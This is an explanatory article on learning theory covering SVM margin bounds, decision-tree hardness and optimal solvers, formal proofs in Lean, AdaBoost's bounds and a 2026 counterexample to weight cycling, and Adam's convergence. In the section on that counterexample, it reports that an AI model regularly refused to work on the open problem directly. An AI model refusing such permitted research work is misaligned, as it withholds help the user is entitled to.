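Grønlund and colleagues returned to counting classifiers. Their proof randomly projects inputs and weights into a low-dimensional space and rounds the projected weights to a grid. A wide margin usually survives this distortion, so it is enough to count the grid points, whose number doesn't depend on the original dimension. They also proved that the bounds in the first three rows can't avoid a logarithm, because on some distributions a classifier with margin γ on all the training data has an error large enough to require one.

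The bound in the last row has no logarithm, but it doesn't contradict this result, because the bad classifier is not the one that SVM training produces. Grønlund and colleagues also showed that every learning algorithm has an error of at least order (R/γ)²/n on some distribution, so only the constant in the last row could still improve.

When some training examples fall inside the margin, the best bounds interpolate between the separable and the general case. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) proved an upper bound that matches the known lower bound, up to a constant, for every share L of such examples. Earlier bounds were too large by up to a factor of √(ln n / ln(e/L)), which is about 1.4 when L = 1% and n = 100,000 examples. Larsen and Schalburg acknowledge that the improvement could be considered small, but it settles how margin,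 sample size and error are related for linear classifiers. Their constant is unspecified, so a practitioner who wants a number would still use the Rademacher bound or a held-out test.

### A well-understood learner with an unreadable model

With ten meaningful features and no kernel, an SVM's model is a weighted sum that a person can check with a calculator. With a Gaussian kernel, its score for a new input x is

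Σ αᵢ · yᵢ · k(xᵢ, x)

The sum runs over the *support vectors*, the training examples with αᵢ above zero. With 5,000 support vectors, a bank officer who wants to know why the model rejected an applicant would have to compare that applicant with 5,000 past borrowers. The weights on the infinitely many hidden features have no plain meaning, so the model is neither simulatable nor decomposable, which may be why Barredo Arrieta's survey marked SVMs with a cross. The kernel SVM is no longer readable, but it keeps the plain SVM's convexity, unique weights, duality gap and margin bound.

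### Decision trees and greedy splitting

A decision tree might test whether a borrower has missed more than two payments, then test income or debts depending on the result, and finally predict repayment or default. In a tree of depth three, every prediction takes at most three tests, and a person can follow all of them.

Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that it is NP-complete to construct an optimal binary decision tree, meaning one that identifies every object in a finite set with the fewest tests on average. Finding the smallest tree that fits a training set is also NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every dataset unless P = NP.

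Most programs grow trees greedily instead. They start with the question that best separates the labels, then repeat the process in each branch and never revise an earlier choice. They often measure how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive labels. On XOR, half the labels are positive, so the impurity is 0.5. A question about either input leaves each branch half positive, so the impurity stays at 0.5. A program that requires each split to reduce impurity stops there with an error of 50%, although a tree of depth two classifies everything correctly. If the data also contain 20 irrelevant features, the first choice depends only on sampling noise, and each irrelevant feature is about as likely to be chosen as each useful input.

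Greedy splitting does have guarantees under assumptions that rule out such cases. Michael Kearns and Yishay Mansour (1996) assumed that among the examples reaching any node, however one reweights them, some available question predicts the label with an error of at most ½ − a. XOR violates this at the first question. Under the assumption, greedy splitting reaches any error ε. For a splitting criterion that they proposed, the tree needs a size of at most

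(1/ε)^(O(1/a²))

For a fixed advantage a, the bound on tree size grows only as a power of 1/ε, but with a = 0.1 the exponent is a constant times 100. The guarantees for the usual splitting criteria, entropy and Gini impurity, are weaker. The theorem helps explain why greedy splitting can work, but it doesn't guarantee a tree small enough to read.

Guy Blanc, Jane Lange and Li-Yang Tan (2019) studied a different greedy rule on uniformly random yes-or-no inputs. Their rule splits on the most *influential* feature, the one most likely to change the label when someone flips it. In XOR, flipping either relevant input always changes the label, so this rule succeeds. If some tree of size s computes the labels exactly, the rule builds one with error at most ε and size at most

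s^(O(log(s/ε)·log(1/ε)))

They also found cases where the rule's tree must be much larger than s. Measuring influence generally requires asking for the labels of altered inputs, which an ordinary training set doesn't contain. The exception is a monotone rule, where changing a feature from no to yes can never change the label from positive to negative. In that case, a feature's influence equals its correlation with the label, so ordinary examples are enough to estimate it.

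### What optimal-tree solvers certify

The hardness results apply when trees can be as deep as the data require. For shallow trees, an exhaustive search may be feasible. With 100 yes-or-no features, a tree of depth four has 15 questions, so there are 10³⁰ ways to choose them. But once the top question is fixed, a program can optimise the two branches separately, and the search then examines about 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, leaves. At depth eight, the same search would examine more than 10¹⁸ leaves.

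Optimal-tree solvers reduce this work by ruling out whole groups of trees at once. GOSDT, a solver that Jimmy Lin and colleagues published in 2020, minimises the training error plus a fixed penalty for every leaf. If two borrowers have identical records but different outcomes, any tree must get one of them wrong. The solver uses facts like this to calculate a lower limit on the penalised error of the trees in each branch of the search. It can skip a branch when that limit is no lower than the penalised error of the best tree found so far. A completed search proves that no tree has a lower penalised training error. If the user stops the search early, the difference between the best tree's penalised error and the overall lower limit still bounds the possible improvement, as the duality gap does for an SVM.

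The certificate covers only the questions the solver could choose from. If a program first limits income to five cut-offs, a tree that uses a sixth might be better. There may also be more than one best tree. On XOR, for example, a tree can test either input first and still classify every case correctly. Two certified runs can therefore produce trees that read quite differently.

The lowest possible training error does not guarantee a low true error, but for small trees the finite-class bound gives a tight limit on the difference. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ depth-three trees on 100 yes-or-no features. With 100,000 examples, the true error of every such tree, greedy or optimal, is within 0.014 of its training error at 95% confidence. If a solver also proves that no depth-three tree has a lower training error than the one it found, that tree's true error is within 0.029 of the lowest that any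 such tree could achieve. A greedy tree has no such guarantee because its optimisation error is unknown, and on XOR that error is as large as 0.5.

### Machine-checked error bounds

For a tree with a single question, called a *decision stump*, both training and the error bound are simple. Even so, Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021) found a mistake in textbook versions of the proof when they wrote it out in full for the proof assistant Lean to check, as described in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*. In their example, a patient has a disease exactly when the level of some protein is at most an unknown threshold t. The learner's estimate of t is the highest level it has seen in a sick patient. This estimate can't exceed t, so the learner makes mistakes only on patients whose levels lie between the estimate and t.

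In the textbook proof, θ is a point below t such that a new patient falls between θ and t with probability exactly ε. If at least one training example lands in that interval, the error is at most ε. The chance that all n examples fall outside the interval is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so 299 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

But such a θ may not exist. Suppose the blood test returns only 0 or 1, each half the time, and t = 0.5. An interval that ends at t then has probability 0 or 0.5, never 0.25. The fix is to take the largest θ for which the interval has probability *at least* ε. The interval is then likely enough to contain a training example if it includes θ, and its probability is at most ε if θ is left out, which limits the error.

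Tassarotti and colleagues found the faulty step in a proof about rectangles in two standard textbooks. A third textbook defines θ correctly but describes its properties as "not hard to see", and proving them turned out to be the hardest part of the formal proof. The theorem is correct, and the books prove it again later by general methods. The formal proof does not check the paper's informal statement of the theorem, which requires one example fewer than the argument needs, apparently because a Lean vector with index n holds n + 1 entries. For ε = δ = 0.5, the informal version would require no examples.

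About a quarter of the stump proof deals with *measurability*, the condition under which an event has a well-defined probability. The same issue arises for error bounds on infinite classes, because the largest gap among uncountably many classifiers need not be measurable. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* by reducing the class to a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every member. The reduction requires each prediction and its average over the distribution to change continuously with the weights. Sonoda and colleagues couldn't find the full set of conditions stated in the standard texts.

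Their Lean proof covers the general Rademacher bound and its application to linear scores, including the limit of R/√n for weights of length at most 1. They regard it as the first systematic formalisation of this method. Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart published a machine-checked bound in 2019, but it covered only finite classes. The Lean project took more than two years, and most of the work was manual. From mid-2025, language models helped with routine steps such as converting between types of number, but they could not reliably construct full proofs. In early 2026, another group released a large AI-assisted Lean library of statistical learning theory, which Sonoda and colleagues describe as largely independent of their own work.

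## AdaBoost: proven error bounds and a long-open convergence question

A decision stump, which classifies examples with a single yes-or-no question, is easy to train and to read but rarely predicts well. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learner that does only slightly better than chance can always be turned into an accurate one. Robert Schapire proved that it can. The best-known method is AdaBoost, which he and Yoav Freund published in 1997. AdaBoost trains a sequence of *weak classifiers*, often stumps or small trees, giving more weight each time to the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. It then combines their predictions by a vote.

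### AdaBoost by hand

AdaBoost gives every training example a weight. The weights add up to 1 and start out equal. Each round has three steps:

1. The weak learner returns a classifier. Its weighted error ε is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
2. The classifier receives a vote of α = ½·ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is larger when ε is smaller.
3. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of every example the classifier got wrong by 1/(2ε), and of every other example by 1/(2(1 − ε)).

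The third step leaves exactly half the total weight on the examples that the classifier got wrong. That classifier is no better than random guessing on the new weights, so the next classifier has to be different.

Take four examples and four weak classifiers:

| Example | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
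| 4 | right | wrong | right | wrong |

With equal weights, h₁ has an error of 0.25 and the others have an error of 0.5. AdaBoost picks h₁ and gives it a vote of ½·ln 3, or 0.55. The weight of example 2 doubles to 0.5, and the other weights each fall to 0.167. In the second round, h₂, h₃ and h₄ each have an error of 0.333. If ties go to the lowest index, AdaBoost picks h₂ and raises the weights of examples 3 and 4.

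| Round | Weights of examples 1 to 4 | Choice | Error | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | h₁ | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.167, 0.5, 0.167, 0.167 | h₂ | 0.333 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.125, 0.375, 0.25, 0.25 | h₁ | 0.375 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | h₃ | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.167, 0.357, 0.333, 0.143 | h₄ | 0.310 | 0.40 |

After five rounds, the vote is right on all four examples. On example 2, for instance, h₁ gives the wrong label a weight of 0.80, but the other three classifiers give the right label a total weight of 1.17. Three of the four classifiers were useless on the original, equally weighted data.

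### Why the training error reaches zero

If every weak classifier beats chance by at least γ on the weighted training data, so that its weighted error ε is at most ½ − γ, then the training error after T rounds is at most exp(−2γ²T).

To prove this, write F(x) for the sum of the votes, counting a vote for +1 as positive and a vote for −1 as negative. Step 3 is the same as multiplying each weight by e^(−α) if the classifier was right and e^α if it was wrong, then dividing by a number Z that makes the weights add up to 1 again. After T rounds, an example that started with weight 1/n therefore has the weight

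(1/n) · exp(−y·F(x)) / (Z₁·Z₂·…·Z_T)

Since the weights add up to 1, the average of exp(−y·F(x)) over the training set equals the product of the Zs. When the vote is wrong, y·F(x) is zero or negative, and the exponential is at least 1. So the share of wrong examples cannot exceed the product. Each Z is

(1 − ε)·e^(−α) + ε·e^α = 2√(ε(1 − ε)) ≤ √(1 − 4γ²) ≤ exp(−2γ²)

and multiplying T of these gives the bound.

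With γ = 0.1, the bound is exp(−0.02·T). With 1,000 examples, the training error is a multiple of 1/1,000, so it must be zero by round 346, when the bound drops below 1/1,000. AdaBoost does not require γ as an input because it measures ε in every round. Anyone can multiply the Zs together as training proceeds.

The assumption is stronger than it may look, since it has to hold for whatever weights AdaBoost produces. A classifier's *edge* is the weight it gets right minus the weight it gets wrong, or 1 − 2ε. In the four-example problem, votes in the ratio 2:1:1:1 give every example a margin of 1/5, meaning that the share of votes for the right label exceeds the share against it by 1/5. Under any weights on the examples, the classifiers' average edge, weighted by their votes, is also 1/5, so at least one has an edge of 1/5 or more. An edge of 1/5 corresponds to an error of 40% and a γ of 0.1.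 The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, in general, the smallest edge the weak learner can be forced down to equals the largest margin that some vote achieves on every example. Assuming weak learning is thus equivalent to assuming that a vote can separate the data with margin 2γ.

### The test error that kept falling

Freund and Schapire also derived an early bound on the true error. The generalisation gap in this bound grows with √(Td/n), where d is the VC dimension of the weak classifiers. This implies that AdaBoost will overfit if it runs for many rounds, but experiments repeatedly found the opposite.

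*Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) reports results on a dataset of letters, where a single decision tree had a test error of 13.8%. AdaBoost with five such trees classified every training example correctly and had a test error of 8.4%. Over the next 995 rounds, the training error stayed at zero and the test error fell to 3.1%, even though the 1,000 trees together had more than two million nodes.

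Their explanation is that the margins were still growing. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5. After 100 rounds, none did. They proved that with high probability, for every threshold θ,

true error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + a term of order √(d/(nθ²))

where the second term leaves out logarithms. The number of rounds doesn't appear. The bound resembles the one for support vector machines, but its proof uses a random committee. Draw N weak classifiers at random, each with a probability proportional to its vote, and let them vote equally. For θ = 0.5, a committee of about 150 is enough to keep its margin on any given example within 0.25 of the full vote's, in the direction that matters, at least 99% of the time. There are at most |H|¹⁵⁰ such committees if the weak learner has |H| classifiers to choose from, and the finite-class bound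 applies to them. It makes no difference whether the full vote has a thousand trees or a million.

AdaBoost also provably raises small margins. Replacing zero with a threshold θ in the training-error proof multiplies each Z by e^(θα). If every round has an error of 40%, then Z is 0.980 and α is 0.203, and the share of examples with margin below θ shrinks exponentially as long as θ is less than about 0.1. Under the same assumption, the best possible margin may be as low as 0.2, and the proof guarantees about half of that.

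Schapire and colleagues conceded that their bounds were too loose for quantitative predictions. What they claimed was a qualitative explanation of the learning curves.

### Breiman's counterexample and the reply

If larger margins are the reason for AdaBoost's low test error, an algorithm that produces even larger margins should do better. In 1999, Leo Breiman built such an algorithm, arc-gv. It differs from AdaBoost only in that it subtracts ½·ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) from the size of each vote, where ρ is the smallest margin so far. Under suitable conditions, this drives the smallest margin to its largest possible value. Breiman ran both algorithms on decision trees with equal numbers of leaves, to keep complexity the same. Arc-gv had uniformly higher margins but a worse test error on almost every dataset. He concluded that the margin explanation was in serious doubt.

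Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 16-leaf trees and 500 rounds, and found the same pattern. They then measured the depth of the trees. In each cell, arc-gv comes first and AdaBoost second:

| Dataset | Smallest margin | Average tree depth | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.64 / 0.61 | 9.71 / 7.86 | 3.04 / 2.46 |
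| Ionosphere | 0.97 / 0.77 | 8.89 / 7.23 | 7.69 / 3.46 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 7.47 / 7.41 | 1.76 / 0.96 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 0.53 / 0.49 | 7.39 / 6.70 | 2.38 / 2.04 |
| DNA splice sites | 0.46 / 0.42 | 7.12 / 6.67 | 3.45 / 3.18 |

Arc-gv's trees were deeper on every dataset. There are far more 16-leaf trees of depth ten than of depth seven, so arc-gv was in effect choosing from a larger class, for which the margin bound allows a larger error. The individual trees also had a larger gap between training and test error. So Breiman had not held complexity equal, and his experiment doesn't contradict the theorem.

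Depth is a less convincing explanation for the digits 1 and 7. There, the two algorithms' trees differ by only 0.06 in average depth, and the gaps between training and test error differ by 0.1 percentage points, but arc-gv's test error is nearly twice AdaBoost's.

Reyzin and Schapire also tried decision stumps, which are all about equally complex. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five datasets, but arc-gv no longer had higher margins overall. Arc-gv's smallest margin was larger than AdaBoost's on three datasets, but its average margin was much smaller on all five (on breast cancer, 0.07 against AdaBoost's 0.27). The bound depends on the whole distribution of margins, so these results again did not contradict it. They were not a real test of the bound either, because that would require equally complex classifiers and uniformly higher margins for arc-gv. Reyzin and Schapire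 could not find a type of weak classifier that gave both.

In 2011, Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proved a sharper bound than Breiman's, which is based on the smallest margin. Their result suggests that the smallest margin may not be crucial. Their bound uses a value they call the Emargin and the training error at that margin. AdaBoost usually had a larger Emargin and a lower test error than a variant called LP-AdaBoost. In later experiments, other researchers improved the margins of a voting classifier at fixed complexity without improving its test error, so margins are probably only part of the explanation.

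### Too many examples and too much trust in labels

How many examples does a learner need if all it can rely on is a weak learner with advantage γ? Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, settled the question up to a constant. For a true error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the best possible number is of order

d/(γ²ε) + ln(1/δ)/ε

Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert (2023), in *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner*, proved that AdaBoost sometimes needs more training examples than an optimal learner, by a factor of at least order ln(1/ε), where ε is the target error. The best known upper bound for AdaBoost has two logarithmic factors, so the exact number of examples it needs is still unknown.

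Their proof pairs AdaBoost with an adversarial weak learner. The correct label is always +1, and the inputs are drawn uniformly from a finite set just large enough that the training set misses some of its points. Because AdaBoost puts a positive weight on every training example in every round, the weak learner can identify the missing points. It returns classifiers that beat chance by γ on the weighted training data but do worse than chance on the missing points. Every round satisfies the weak-learning assumption, but the final vote is still wrong on many of the missing points.

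Larsen and Ritzert's optimal learner avoids this by running a version of AdaBoost on many overlapping parts of the data and taking a majority vote of the resulting majority votes. With 100,000 examples, that means about 9,200 runs. A later version needs only a logarithmic number of random resamples. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2024) describes the sample-size question as fully understood in theory and argues for comparing the optimal learners empirically. The result against AdaBoost mostly limits what anyone can prove about it from the weak-learning assumption alone, since an ordinary tree program isn't designed to fail on unseen inputs.

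Wrong labels are a more practical danger. An example that the weak classifiers keep getting wrong at ε = 0.4 gains 25% in weight each round, so after 20 rounds its weight is nearly 90 times as large. If the label is a clerical error, AdaBoost puts increasing weight on reproducing the wrong label. The training-error guarantee may also no longer apply. When two identical inputs have opposite labels, no classifier can beat chance if the weight is split equally between them, so γ is zero.

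Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2008 that even a little random label noise can defeat AdaBoost and a broad family of boosting algorithms that minimise a convex loss. For each algorithm and any nonzero noise rate below one half, there is a dataset that the algorithm learns perfectly from clean labels but on which it does no better than chance once labels flip at that rate. These datasets were constructed for the proof, and AdaBoost can do well on ordinary noisy data. But neither the training-error bound nor the margin bound can be used to predict this failure.

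### Do the weights settle into a cycle?

The training-error bound guarantees that the model's error on the training set converges, but it doesn't describe how the example weights behave in the long run. If γ is positive, the weights can't settle at one point, because the classifier AdaBoost has just used has an edge of zero on the new weights, and the next one must have an edge of at least 2γ. The simplest remaining possibility is that the weights repeat in a cycle.

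Suppose there are three examples and three classifiers, each wrong about a different example, and AdaBoost always picks the classifier with the lowest weighted error. If the examples start with equal weights, their weights after four rounds are 0.5, 0.1875 and 0.3125. Over further rounds, the weights approach a repeating three-round cycle in which the values 0.5, 0.309 and 0.191 rotate among the examples.

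Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2004), in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost*, studied such loops as a dynamical system, in which each round maps one set of weights to the next. They found stable cycles that let them calculate AdaBoost's output exactly in certain cases, and used the same approach to show that AdaBoost does not always reach the largest possible margin. The version that always picks the best available classifier is called exhaustive AdaBoost or "Optimal AdaBoost", a term that Belanich and Ortiz (2015), in *Some Open Problems in Optimal AdaBoost and Decision Stumps*, attribute to the 2004 paper.

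In *Open Problem*, presented at the learning theory conference COLT, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2012) asked whether AdaBoost's weights always converge to a cycle. A positive answer would have let researchers study the algorithm's long-run behaviour by analysing a finite loop.

### Two components that never fall into step

Erik Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, showed that AdaBoost's weights do not always converge to a finite cycle. He constructed a dataset of 2,500 examples and eight weak classifiers on which they never do, however AdaBoost breaks ties. The dataset's weak-learning margin is 1/5, so γ is 0.1 in the notation used here. The training-error bound still applies, so AdaBoost classifies all 2,500 examples correctly within 392 rounds.

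The dataset combines two small problems, A and B. Problem A is the problem from the start of this section, with four examples and four classifiers. Problem B has the same four examples plus a fifth, which only h₂ gets wrong. Each example in the combined dataset pairs one example from A with one from B, so there are 20 kinds of example. Four of the eight classifiers look only at the A part and four only at the B part. Wang repeats each kind between 7 and 306 times, so that equal weights on the 2,500 examples give the 20 kinds the starting weights he wants.

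With these starting weights, a round that uses an A classifier changes only the weights of the A parts, and likewise for B. AdaBoost is in effect running two separate problems, and in each round it works on the one with the larger edge. On its own, each problem approaches the same loop of ten rounds, made up of two bursts of five. At the start of a burst, the best edge in a problem is about 0.274 plus twice that problem's distance from the loop, so AdaBoost works on the problem that is further from the loop. The edges in the rest of the burst are larger, so it finishes all five rounds before it can switch to the other problem.

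Each burst multiplies A's distance by about 0.307 or B's distance by about 0.452. Starting from equal distances, with A first, the bursts go A, B, B, A, B, A, B, B, A. If the logarithms of the two rates were in the ratio 3 to 2, then two A bursts and three B bursts would shrink both distances by the same factor, and the pattern could repeat. The actual ratio is about 1.48, and it is irrational. The two distances have to stay comparable, which forces A's share of the bursts towards

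ln(0.452) / (ln(0.307) + ln(0.452)) ≈ 0.4026

with the exact rates in place of the rounded ones. A repeating pattern has a rational share, so the pattern never becomes periodic. Each A burst also switches the A weights between two distinct arrangements. If the weights converged to a cycle, those switches would eventually follow a repeating pattern, and so would the bursts.

Wang uses algebra to prove that the ratio of the logarithms is irrational, since no decimal calculation can show this. Each exact rate is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients that cannot be factored. The roots of A's polynomial multiply to ½, and those of B's multiply to 1. If the ratio were rational, some power of A's rate would equal some power of B's. Taking the corresponding products of roots on both sides would then make a power of ½ equal to 1, which is impossible.

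The error bounds still hold because they do not require the weights to converge. Averages over many rounds can also converge when the weights do not, as they do in both problems here. Over a full loop, the votes for h₁ to h₄ add up in the ratio 2:1:1:1 in both problems, and the shares of A and B bursts converge. The normalised vote therefore converges too, and its smallest margin approaches 1/5, the largest possible. These examples do not settle whether such averages converge on every dataset.

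Wang's proof covers a small neighbourhood of starting weights with the same product structure, so it also doesn't show that AdaBoost commonly fails to settle into a cycle. According to a summary from the project, computer scans with up to seven weak classifiers found only cycles, one of them 219 rounds long.

### The certificate and the language models

Part of the proof relies on a program that checks 16 items, including the existence of the common ten-round loop, the rates of contraction and the first 140 rounds from the starting weights. In each of those rounds, the program confirms that the chosen classifier beats every alternative by more than 10⁻⁸. It encloses each irrational number between two fractions and rounds outwards, so rounding can't produce a false confirmation.

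The main program uses SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and a second program in SageMath rechecks the main inequalities. Both use the same mathematical specification and share some of the checking code, so an error in the specification would affect both. People have to check the written proof that extends these finite facts to infinitely many rounds. In the machine-checked perceptron proofs, by contrast, the proof assistant verified the whole argument.

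Language models produced most of the mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the key technical arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and criticised GPT-5.4 Pro's attempts and proposed what to try next, but it regularly refused to work on the problem directly because it identified the problem as open. Wang chose the directions, passed text between the two models and reviewed the results. The saved record contains 133 prompts to GPT-5.4 Pro and about 64 hours of response time. The first solution took roughly two weeks.

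GPT-5.4 Pro first tried to prove that the weights always cycle. After many failures, it found that AdaBoost can split into competing subsystems and that an irrational ratio between them would refute the conjecture. Claude then outlined two possible paths, a proof and a counterexample. The next few attempts again sought a proof, and Wang reports that he had to tell the model explicitly to try to disprove the conjecture. Once it had settled on building a counterexample from small tables, it needed much less guidance. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra later helped simplify the argument.

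Wang thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would have found the construction as quickly without the models. He reports that reviewing the argument and the certificate took longer than producing them. The models removed many false claims by criticizing each other's work, but people reading the proof found gaps that the models had missed.

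## Adam and Muon: convergence proofs for the optimisers of large models

The optimisers that train large language models have no error bounds like AdaBoost's, which hold even when its weights never settle into a cycle. Even a modest convergence guarantee has been hard to prove for them. The main ones are Adam, the default for about a decade, and Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2024. Both are variants of stochastic gradient descent. Adam's inventors published an incorrect convergence proof along with the method.

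### Convergence without convexity

Because the loss of a neural network isn't convex, the usual guarantee is only that the gradient becomes small on average over the run. It rests on three standard assumptions:

- The loss f has a lower limit, and training starts at most Δ above it.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that moving the weights by a distance r changes the gradient by at most L·r.
- The gradient g from a random batch of examples is right on average, and its expected squared distance from the true gradient is at most σ².

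For plain stochastic gradient descent, the proof takes a few lines. Smoothness implies that

f(w − ηg) ≤ f(w) − η·(∇f(w)·g) + ½Lη²·|g|²

If the step size η is at most 1/L, averaging over the noise shows that one step lowers the loss by at least ½η·|∇f(w)|² − ½Lη²σ². The total fall over T steps can't exceed Δ, so the average squared gradient is at most

2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ²

Short steps make the first term large, and long steps make the second term large. The best η is proportional to 1/√T. Once T is large enough for this η to be below 1/L, the bound becomes

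expected average of |∇f| ≤ (8LΔσ²/T)^(1/4)

This is the T^(−1/4) rate that appears throughout the literature. Halving the bound takes 2⁴ = 16 times as many steps. If LΔσ² = 1, for example, the bound is 0.1 after 80,000 steps and 0.05 after 1.28 million.

The theorem guarantees only that the gradient is small on average over the run, so it could be larger at the last step. People usually describe this as convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but such a point may not exist, as with logistic regression on separable data.

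### Adam's update and its first proof

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number, typically 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. The original version also corrects m and v for starting at zero. With β₂ = 0.999, v averages over roughly the last thousand gradients. Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size. A weight whose gradient is always 5 and one whose gradient is always 0.005 both have m/√v = 1, so both move by η per step.

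Kingma and Ba (2014) analysed Adam for convex losses in an online setting. In each round, an opponent chooses a loss function, and the learner incurs that loss at its current weights. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight. Kingma and Ba claimed that regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, comparable to the best known bound, so the regret per round would shrink to zero. Even a correct proof would not have covered neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

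In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) identified the error. Proofs of this type add up the changes in 1/(step size) from round to round, and the sum reduces to one manageable term only if no weight's step size ever grows. In Adam, a step size can grow because v falls after a run of small gradients, and the update divides by √v.

### How Adam moves the wrong way

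Reddi and colleagues also showed that the theorem itself was false. In their counterexample, a single weight w must stay between −1 and 1, and the training set has n batches. The loss is n·w on one batch and −w on each of the others. These losses add up to w, so the best weight is −1.

Take n = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, and go through the batches in order. The gradients are 3, −1, −1, and then the same again. After a few rounds, v repeats too, and each pass moves the weight as follows, in multiples of η:

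| Gradient | v | Plain gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −3 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +1 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +1 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Whole pass | | −1 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

Plain gradient descent correctly moves left, but Adam moves right until it reaches +1, the worst point available. The large gradient raises v in the same step that Adam uses it, so Adam divides it by nearly 3. It has mostly decayed out of v by the time the small gradients arrive, so Adam divides them by little more than 1. As a result, the rare but important large gradient has hardly more effect than a single small one.

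Neither shuffling the batches nor shrinking η in proportion to 1/√k at step k prevents this. More generally, Reddi and colleagues proved that for any β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is an n for which Adam converges to the wrong end.

### AMSGrad and why practitioners kept Adam

Their repair, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example, that value stays at 8.21, and the last column of the table shows the weight moving in the right direction again. But one unusually large gradient early in training can shorten a weight's steps for the rest of the run.

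Phuong and Phong (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found an error in the convergence proof for AMSGrad, the repaired version of Adam. The proof treated some of the method's settings as equal when they were not, a mistake also present in the original Adam proof. The paper gives a simple convex counterexample to that step, a new proof for AMSGrad and a modified algorithm called AdamX.

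*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) reports that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, although AMSGrad has better guarantees. Practitioners had little reason to switch, because Adam kept working. The divergence theorem applies when β₁ < √β₂, which is true of both Adam's default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and the settings (0.9, 0.95) that developers used for GPT-3 and the Llama and DeepSeek series. For several years, this theorem, the best-known one about Adam, seemed to predict failures that hardly anyone observed.

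### Fixing the problem before the settings

In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the discrepancy to whether the problem or the hyperparameters are chosen first. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then look for a number of batches that makes Adam fail, whereas practitioners start with a dataset and batch size and then tune β₁ and β₂. Every problem can therefore still have a setting that works, even if every setting fails on some problem.

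In the three-batch example, raising β₂ from 0.1 to 0.999 keeps v almost constant at about 3.7, and each pass moves the weight by −0.52η, in the right direction. But with β₂ = 0.999 and β₁ still at 0, the weight drifts the wrong way again once there are 64 or more batches, because v falls during the long run of small gradients. An even larger β₂ fixes that case too.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this works in general for smooth losses, including non-convex ones. They allow more noise than the standard assumption, which fails even for most linear regressions because the noise there grows as the weights move away from the solution. Their condition on the batch losses fᵢ is

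Σ|∇fᵢ(w)|² ≤ D₁·|∇f(w)|² + D₀

where D₀ limits how much the batches can still disagree when the overall gradient is zero. With steps that shrink as 1/√k, Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem. The threshold rises with the number of batches, so smaller batches need a larger β₂. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, had already proved a version for training that reshuffles the batches on each pass. The 2026 paper also covers batches drawn at random with replacement.

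Adam can diverge when β₂ is small. For any number of batches from three upwards, and a large enough D₁, there is a problem on which Adam's weights, gradients and loss all go to infinity for a region of small-β₂ settings. This region expands to cover every setting as the number of batches grows, which recovers the result of Reddi and colleagues. Experiments with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on two small image datasets showed a similar but milder effect. The training loss was low for almost every β₁ when β₂ was large, and about 1.4 times as high when both were small.

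What "converges" means depends on D₀. If D₀ is zero, as when a network can fit every batch perfectly, the gradient at the best step of the run shrinks to zero. With persistent noise, Adam reaches only a neighbourhood of the stationary points. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, writes out how the bound depends on β₂. Once the gradient is small, its square at the best step is in effect at most of order

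log T/((1 − β₂)·√T) + (1 − β₂)

with D₀ held fixed. Raising β₂ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the second term ten times smaller. It also makes the first term ten times larger, and offsetting that takes about a hundred times as many steps.

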